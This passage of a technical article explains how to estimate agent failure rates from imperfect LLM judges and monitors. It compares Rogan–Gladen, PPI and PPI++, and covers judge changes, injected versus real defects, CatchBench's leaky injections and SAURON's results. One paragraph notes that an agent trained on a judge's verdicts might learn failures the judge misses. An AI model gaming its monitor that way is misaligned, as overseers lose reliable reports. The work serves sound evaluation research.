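The data don't establish that AI reviewers repeat each other six times as often as human reviewers do, because the false-alarm rate is based on only three errors in 94 pairs and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. As a result, the interval for human pairs runs from 0% to 7.7%. The interval for AI pairs is well above that, at 16.2% to 25.4%, so AI reviewers clearly do repeat each other more often.

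Kim and colleagues also acknowledge assuming the same error rates for every kind of pair. The AI reviewers wrote in a fixed format with a claim and supporting quotations, while the human reviewers wrote freely, so some kinds of pair may be easier for the judge to compare than others.

### Using human labels directly

A tester who can get human labels for a random sample of the monitored runs doesn't need to estimate the two error rates separately. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the detector's net error on that sample and subtracts it from the reported rate:

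estimate = reported rate − (reported rate in the sample − human failure rate in the sample)

A later version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the detector an adjustable weight:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + weight × (reported rate in the other runs − reported rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and with a weight of 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how strongly the detector's verdicts correlate with those labels.

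Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method and prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when both use the same random sample. They also derive an estimator with the smallest possible variance, which for yes-or-no verdicts is equivalent to PPI++ with the best weight.

Putting detector A's error rates into these variance formulas shows when the detector is worth using. The table assumes 1,000 runs with human labels and another 10,000 with only the detector's verdict:

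| Method | Margin if 2% of runs fail | Margin if 30% fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels only | ±0.9 points | ±2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.7 points | ±2.1 points |
| PPI | ±1.5 points | ±1.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±0.8 points | ±1.7 points |

When 2% of runs fail, the detector is wrong in about 5% of runs, so Rogan–Gladen and PPI are both less precise than using human labels alone. PPI++ gives the detector's output a weight of about 0.24 and is slightly more precise than human labels alone. When 30% of runs fail, all three methods are more precise than human labels alone.

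Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address the case where human labels are scarce. Their method finds the failure rate and judge error rates that together best fit all the data, considering only error rates within a range that the labelled sample makes plausible. This restriction adds some bias but reduces random variation. In their tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that separates cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, which makes the typical error only about 16% smaller.

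PPI needs a sample with the same mix of cases as the runs whose failure rate it corrects, and a test set of injected defects and clean controls doesn't have that mix. Suppose detector A flags 90 of 100 injected defects and 5 of 100 clean controls. It reports a failure rate of 47.5% on this test set, where the true rate is 50%, so its net error is −2.5 points. On runs with a true failure rate of 2%, it reports 6.7%. Subtracting the net error raises that to 9.2%, which is further from the true rate. Rogan–Gladen gives 2% because it uses the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, and the proportion of failures in the test set doesn't affect either rate.

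According to Lee and colleagues, the main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it remains unbiased when the test set and the monitored runs contain different proportions of failures. This holds only if the detector's error rates are the same in both. If the monitored system fails in less obvious ways than the test cases, the detector will catch a smaller share of its failures, and the corrected rate will be wrong.

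### One calibration for two models

Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for several models saves work, but it can reverse a comparison between the models, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

In an invented example, models X and Y both fail 10% of the time, and a judge catches 60% of each model's failures. Its false-alarm rate is 20% on X and 25% on Y, perhaps because Y writes in an unusual style. The judge therefore reports failure rates of 24% for X and 28.5% for Y. Correcting both with the error rates measured on X gives 10% for X but 21% for Y. The correction enlarges the false difference from 4.5 points to more than 11 because it divides by J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.4 on X.

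Fiedler tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two language models answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, when Mistral Large was the judge:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
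| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead with half as many labels as the separate Rogan–Gladen calibrations, although its interval narrowly excluded the true difference.

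PPI++ does better because its weight on the judge falls towards zero as J does, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its errors grow as J falls. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ loses this advantage if several models share one calibration, because removing the bias then requires a weight of 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. A clear difference is a useful warning, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been zero, yet the shared correction still favoured the wrong model. Even when J is identical, the judge's error rates can differ between models. If its detection and false-alarm rates are both five points higher on one model, J doesn't change, but a shared correction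 still makes that model look worse. Comparing the detection rates and false-alarm rates separately would reveal this problem.

### When the judge changes

Every version of the correction assumes that the error rates from the test still hold when the detector is in use. Changing the judge model can break that assumption. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave the same tasks to eight judges. On LLMBar, a difficult test of choosing the better of two answers, replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with the 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Between successive releases of another model, MiniMax M2, accuracy on tests of this kind changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

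The judges' biases also varied. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax judges.

Yang and colleagues report accuracy rather than detection and false-alarm rates, so their results show that judges differ but can't be used to calculate a new correction. Equal accuracy alone doesn't justify keeping the old correction. Suppose detector A is replaced by a judge with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and clean cases, both are right 92.5% of the time. But on a system that fails in 2% of runs, the new judge flags 11.7% of runs, while detector A flags 6.7%. Applying detector A's correction to the 11.7% gives an estimated failure rate of 7.9%, almost four times the true rate.

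The judge can change even if its name doesn't, as Mohammadi's reply-only judge did when newer software served the same model. A team should therefore record the model version, instructions and serving software with the error rates, and measure the rates again when any of these three changes.

Repeating the measurement takes fairly little work. Fiedler points out that a new judge can assess the existing labelled cases without new human labelling. Injected defects and clean controls can be reused in the same way, but the correction still requires the detector to catch injected defects at the same rate as real failures.

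## Whether injected defects stand in for real ones

A detection rate measured on injected defects describes those defects, and another injector can give the same detector a very different rate.

Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, show how different. They made mutants of short Python programs from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP, that come with a few basic tests and a much larger second set. A mutant that passes the basic tests but fails the larger set is a verified fault that the basic tests missed. The share of such mutants depended on how Kiele and colleagues made them:

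| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool that applies fixed rules | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Language models that saw the program | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Language models that also saw the basic tests and had to evade them | 87.7% | 79.1% |

The basic tests were the same in every row, and the faults were about equally subtle, judging by how many of the larger set's tests they failed. The last row is therefore high because the models aimed at gaps in the tests. None of these figures measures the share of programmers' own mistakes that the tests would miss.

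### Mutants and programmers' mistakes

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. Test suites that detected more of the real faults also detected more mutants, even after the researchers accounted for code coverage, the share of a program that the tests run. That control matters because a suite that runs more code tends to find more faults of every kind.

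They also looked for mutants coupled to each real fault, meaning tests that expose the fault also kill those mutants. Common mutation operators produced coupled mutants for 73% of the faults. For another 17%, including some mistakes in the choice of algorithm, better operators would probably not have helped.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, controlled for the size of the test suite. Larger suites kill more mutants and find more real faults, so mutation score and fault detection can rise together even if they are barely related among suites of equal size. Using real faults in C and Java programs, they found only weak correlations when they held size fixed. Still, the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

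The two studies agree more than you would expect from their titles. Raising a test suite's mutation score tends to make the suite better at finding real faults, but the score is a poor predictor of how many the suite will find. For a judge that lists problems, the number it lists matters in much the same way as the size of a test suite.

Even with a strong correlation, the two detection rates can differ. In the code-judging study described earlier, for instance, GPT-4-turbo caught a far larger share of the mutants than of the natural mistakes.

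### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write mutants that look more like programmers' mistakes. Kiele and colleagues cite a comparison in which mutants from one such system, LLMut, had a real-fault detection rate 1.8 times that of rule-based mutants. However, more of LLMut's mutants were duplicates and fewer compiled.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on language models. An engineer names a concern, such as privacy, and the system writes relevant faults that the existing tests miss, then writes tests to catch them. It produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests from 10,795 Android classes. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests and considered 36% relevant to privacy. These figures show that the tests were useful, but not that the faults were realistic, because an engineer can accept a good test without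 believing that anyone would make the mistake it catches.

More realistic mutants also don't show how often each kind of mistake occurs. Someone could inject one convincing example of every fault in a company's records and still get the wrong detection rate, because rare faults would count as much as common ones.

### Defects that are too easy

Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, studied programs that score translations, speech transcripts and ranked lists. They damaged outputs, for example by deleting a word or swapping two, and measured how often the score fell. They call this rate local accuracy because they calculate it separately for each context, such as the outputs of one translation system.

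The result depends on the type of damage. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share, ignores word order, so it can detect a deletion but never a swap. To avoid relying on one kind of damage, Deviyani and Diaz applied four randomly chosen kinds to each translation and transcript. Averaging makes the result less erratic, but it doesn't make the damage typical of real errors. If ROUGE-1 detected three of the four kinds every time and never detected the swap, its accuracy would be 75%, however often real systems swap words.

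Accuracy also depends on the quality of the original. In English-to-German translation, it was low when the original translation was poor and rose almost steadily as the originals got better. An error is harder to notice in a translation that already has many. This is a problem for any test that injects defects into clean runs, because real failures often occur in runs where several other things have also gone slightly wrong.

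Deviyani and Diaz also warn that some damaged outputs are unlike anything a good system would produce. A strong translation system rarely drops a word at random. It is more likely to choose a word that reads naturally but has the wrong meaning, and a detector can be excellent at finding missing words but poor at finding wrong ones.

### CatchBench and a flaw in its own data

An injector may leave a trace unrelated to the failure. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a severe case in their own benchmark, which tests methods for auditing AI agents. One part, Gold, contains 188 successful runs by programming agents, each with a clean version and a version with one planted fault.

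Each run has a list of steps, with links showing which earlier step a later one relied on. Zhao and colleagues planted two kinds of fault. In 82 runs, they redirected a link to an older version of a file, as if the agent had used out-of-date information. In the other 106, they removed a link, as if the agent had acted without looking anything up.

They required an injection to pass five tests before its results could count as evidence:

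- The fault corresponds to a documented way that agents fail.
- A detector that knows only how the data was made can't easily find the fault.
- Faulty and clean runs look alike overall.
- The labels don't depend on any detector.
- People confirm that the planted fault is a real one, and the links themselves are reliable.

To check whether the injection left traces, Zhao and colleagues wrote a rule that used no information about failure. The software that prepared the clean runs had linked every step on a file to the most recent earlier step on the same file. Both kinds of fault break that pattern, so the rule looked for a step that broke it. It ranked the planted step first in all 188 faulty runs and flagged none of the 188 clean ones. Repeating the injection with five different random seeds gave the same result.

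The rule's paired difference is therefore 1.0, the highest possible score, so pairing offers no protection here. A better control would break the pattern harmlessly, for example by redirecting a link to an older but identical version of a file.

The injector's limits also gave a milder clue to the defects' locations. It could redirect a link only at a step that had one, so a rule that picked any step with a link found 17% of the redirected links, compared with 3% by chance. When Zhao and colleagues ranked only the steps that the injector could have chosen, about seven per run, the rule did no better than chance. The broken pattern remains a clue even with this restriction.

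They rebuilt the test with 660 customer-service runs. This time they changed a value, such as an identifier passed to a tool, and then had the software recompute all the links. The replacement came from the same field in another run and differed from the values around it about as much as the original had. Six simple rules that checked for traces such as an odd format or an unusual position scored close to chance. A seventh rule, based on the definition of the fault, found every planted value, which shows that the faults were detectable.

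Even so, Zhao and colleagues didn't reach a conclusion. They had shown that three of the six rules could detect a trace when one was present. The other three might have found nothing because they didn't work, just as a monitor might report no failures because it is broken. They had also adjusted the injector while looking at these same checks, and nobody had yet reviewed the faults by hand. The case for the redirected-link fault was weaker still, because the 660 runs had only 16 suitable places for it. They therefore don't use either version as evidence about how well the audit methods work.

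The rule that used the definition had already exposed a bug in the scoring program. An early version of the program removed the planted step from the list of candidates, so every method scored zero, even this rule, which was certain to be right.

Another part of CatchBench tests whether a detector can identify the permissions an agent's task doesn't need. In one of the six data sources, the needed tool always comes first in the list, so a rule that flags every tool but the first finds all 510 unneeded ones with no false alarms. The best language-model judge had an F1 score of 0.99 on that source, which may reflect good reasoning, the order of the list, or both. Shuffling the lists and running the judge again would show how much the order helped.

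Any tester can quickly write a program that tries to separate the defect arm from the clean arm using only length, position or formatting. If it succeeds, a high score from a judge on the same data shows very little about whether the judge can detect defects.

### A different mix of failures

Suppose a detector catches 95% of crashes and 30% of wrong answers. If 80% of the injected defects are crashes and the rest are wrong answers, its measured detection rate is 82%. If 80% of the real failures are wrong answers and the rest are crashes, it catches 43% of real failures. On a system that fails in 10% of runs, the detector would flag 4.3% of runs if it raised no false alarms. Dividing by the measured detection rate of 82% would give an estimated failure rate of 5.2%, about half the true rate.

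Testers who know the real mix of failures can reweight the results by multiplying the detection rate for each type by that type's share of real failures and adding up the products. Deviyani and Diaz raise the same issue about their own method, which gives every damaged output equal weight, and note that the real proportions are hard to estimate.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found that real failures can include types that nobody injected. The study tested inexpensive monitors that look for unusual behavior in an agent's steps, using injected faults that included loops, drifting goals, repeated tool errors and corrupted data. Dubey also ran agents 30 times without injected faults, and 11 runs failed. In seven of those, the agent stopped without giving an answer. The monitors couldn't detect these silent stops, but a five-line program that checks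 for a final answer caught all seven.

Three more of the 11 failures were invented counts, and the monitors caught one of them. When Dubey ranked all the runs by the monitors' suspicion scores, the real failures ranked no higher than they would have by chance. With only 11 failures, the true share of silent stops could be anywhere from 31% to 89%, but these failures are enough to show that the list of injected faults was missing a common kind of failure.

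### A simulated judge and a measured one

In the same study, Dubey simulated a two-stage system in which a monitor checks every step and calls a language-model judge only when something looks suspicious. The simulation generated the monitor's input directly, without running an agent, and assumed that the judge would catch 90% of failures and raise false alarms 2% of the time. On those assumptions, the system kept 82% of the detection achieved by judging every step, with 8% of the calls to the judge.

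Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It caught 54.8% of the failures (95% interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms 5.2% of the time. With those rates in the simulation and everything else unchanged, the share of detection kept fell from 82% to 43%, but the saving in calls remained.

The judge's average also combines very different detection rates for different types of defect. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the corrupted data. The monitor caught all the corrupted data on the same collection of runs. The two may therefore work well together, but how well depends on which failures occur.

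### SAURON on planted and natural failures

SAURON, Scale AI's verifier, caught 97% of the injected faults in PA_Fault. Sanayei and colleagues also tested it on TRAIL, a collection of recorded agent runs in which people marked 841 errors of 21 types. On the 117 runs from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, SAURON had a weighted F1 score of 0.53. The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that SAURON's ability falls by almost half on real errors.

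The 97% is a detection rate, whereas F1 also depends on false alarms and on how common failures are. A detector with SAURON's 97% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.97 if half the cases were failures, 0.90 if 10% were, and 0.49 if 1% were. Rarity probably explains little of the 0.53, though, because TRAIL has enough errors for a typical category to appear in up to about a quarter of the runs, and the weighting favours common categories.

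TRAIL is also a harder task than PA_Fault. In PA_Fault, SAURON gets one criterion aimed at the planted fault. On TRAIL, it has to check for all 21 types of error without access to the final state of the environment, and a detected error counts toward F1 only if SAURON gives it the right type. SAURON cited 73% of the marked error locations on GAIA but gave both the right location and the right type for only 44%.

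The 73% is the closest counterpart to the 97%, because false alarms don't lower either figure. On TRAIL's 31 programming runs, SAURON cited only 43% of the locations but its weighted F1 was higher, at 0.68, so which set of runs looks harder depends on the measure.

A better comparison comes from another part of the same paper. Sanayei and colleagues took 100 unaltered runs by the agent they had used for PA_Fault, and people judged whether each run met a list of criteria, 2,586 in all. About 30% of the criteria were unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, the default versions of the verifiers caught these shares of the natural and injected failures:

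| Verifier | Natural failures caught | Injected failures caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAURON | 97% | 97% |
| Gandalf | 94% | 52% |
| Archipelago | 92% | 58% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 86% | 78% |
| Autorubric | 83% | 51% |

SAURON's rate is the same in both columns, so its lower scores on TRAIL are probably due more to the different task than to injection. For the other verifiers, the injected faults were harder than the natural ones. Gandalf's false-alarm rate also rose from about 4% on the natural criteria to 43% on the controls in the injected test.

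The mix of faults explains much of this, since many injected faults are visible only in the log, which these two verifiers and Archipelago don't read by default. Only 16% of the natural criteria concern the agent's actions, and some of those actions leave evidence elsewhere. The injected results therefore greatly underestimate Gandalf's performance on ordinary runs. But they would become more relevant if developers trained an agent with Gandalf's verdicts as the reward, because the agent might learn to fail in ways that Gandalf doesn't check.

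### Why real failures are not enough

Testing only on real failures would avoid these problems, but there are usually too few of them. Dubey planned a study of fabricated facts that needed at least ten examples, but the 55 planned runs produced only two, so Dubey made no claim about detection. Making the task or the instructions harder can provoke more real failures. Dubey did this and obtained 26 fabrications, but the same collection had only two healthy runs, too few to set the monitor's normal range.

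Collections of real failures also tend to leave out what existing detectors miss. Suppose a system has 50 obvious failures and 50 hidden ones, and the current detector catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the hidden ones. If a team builds its collection from that detector's flags, it gets 45 obvious failures and 5 hidden ones. On this collection, a new detector with the same catch rates would score 82%, and one that catches 10% of the obvious failures and 90% of the hidden ones would score 18%. Both catch half of all the failures, and the second would be much more useful to a team already using the current detector.

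CatchBench contains an example of this effect. For three of its sources of agent configurations, a permission counted as unneeded only if two language models both flagged it. Both models therefore have a detection rate of 100% on these labels, and their F1 scores are 0.82 and 0.96, compared with 0.70 for a model that had no part in the labelling. Zhao and colleagues exclude the two labelling models from the comparison for this reason. The mutant study by Just and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it includes only faults that developers had found and fixed.

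Human and model labels also differ on what counts as a failure. On one of the three sources, the two labelling models agreed on only 75% of permissions. Sanayei and colleagues read all 65 cases in which SAURON and the human labels differed on the natural criteria, and found that all but three were disputes about how to interpret the criterion. In one of these disputes, the criterion asked for a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the agent had written "May 22", which SAURON marked as a failure and the annotators didn't. An injected defect avoids many such disputes because the tester writes the criterion and the fault together, but for the same reason it may be clearer than a real case.

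### Using both kinds of evidence

Injected defects help find blind spots. If a detector misses every planted instance of a fault, its users know what to fix, however rare that fault is in practice. Injected defects also help compare versions, because a tester can run the old and new detectors on the same cases and see which defects the new one no longer catches.

A detector's improvement on injected defects calls for more caution, because its developers may have written the new version with those defects in mind. Hiding some of the defects from the developers gives a fairer result. Dubey wrote a set of checks after reading one group of failed runs, and a check of the agent's arithmetic caught 60% of them. The same check caught 54% on 120 new runs.

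Estimating how often the system fails requires a labelled sample of real runs, including ones the detector didn't flag. A team can sample flagged and unflagged runs separately and combine the results:

true rate = reported rate × share of flagged runs that failed + (1 − reported rate) × share of unflagged runs that failed

Detector B from the first worked example flags 2% of runs, and all of its flags are real. If someone reads 300 of its unflagged runs, about 24 (8%) will turn out to be failures. The estimated true failure rate is then 2% + 0.98 × 8%, or about 10%, so the detector catches about 20% of real failures. If it had caught 60% of the injected defects, the tester could examine the 24 missed failures to find the reason for the gap and write new mutation operators based on them.

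For detector A, 300 unflagged runs contain 0.6 failures on average, so the reader will probably find none. Finding none would put a 95% upper bound of 1% on the share of unflagged runs that failed, or 0.93% of all runs. Correct flags make up 1.8% of all runs, so if that figure is accurate, the detector catches at least about two thirds of real failures. Raising that lower bound to 85% would take about 900 unflagged runs without a failure, but a sample that large would probably contain one or two.
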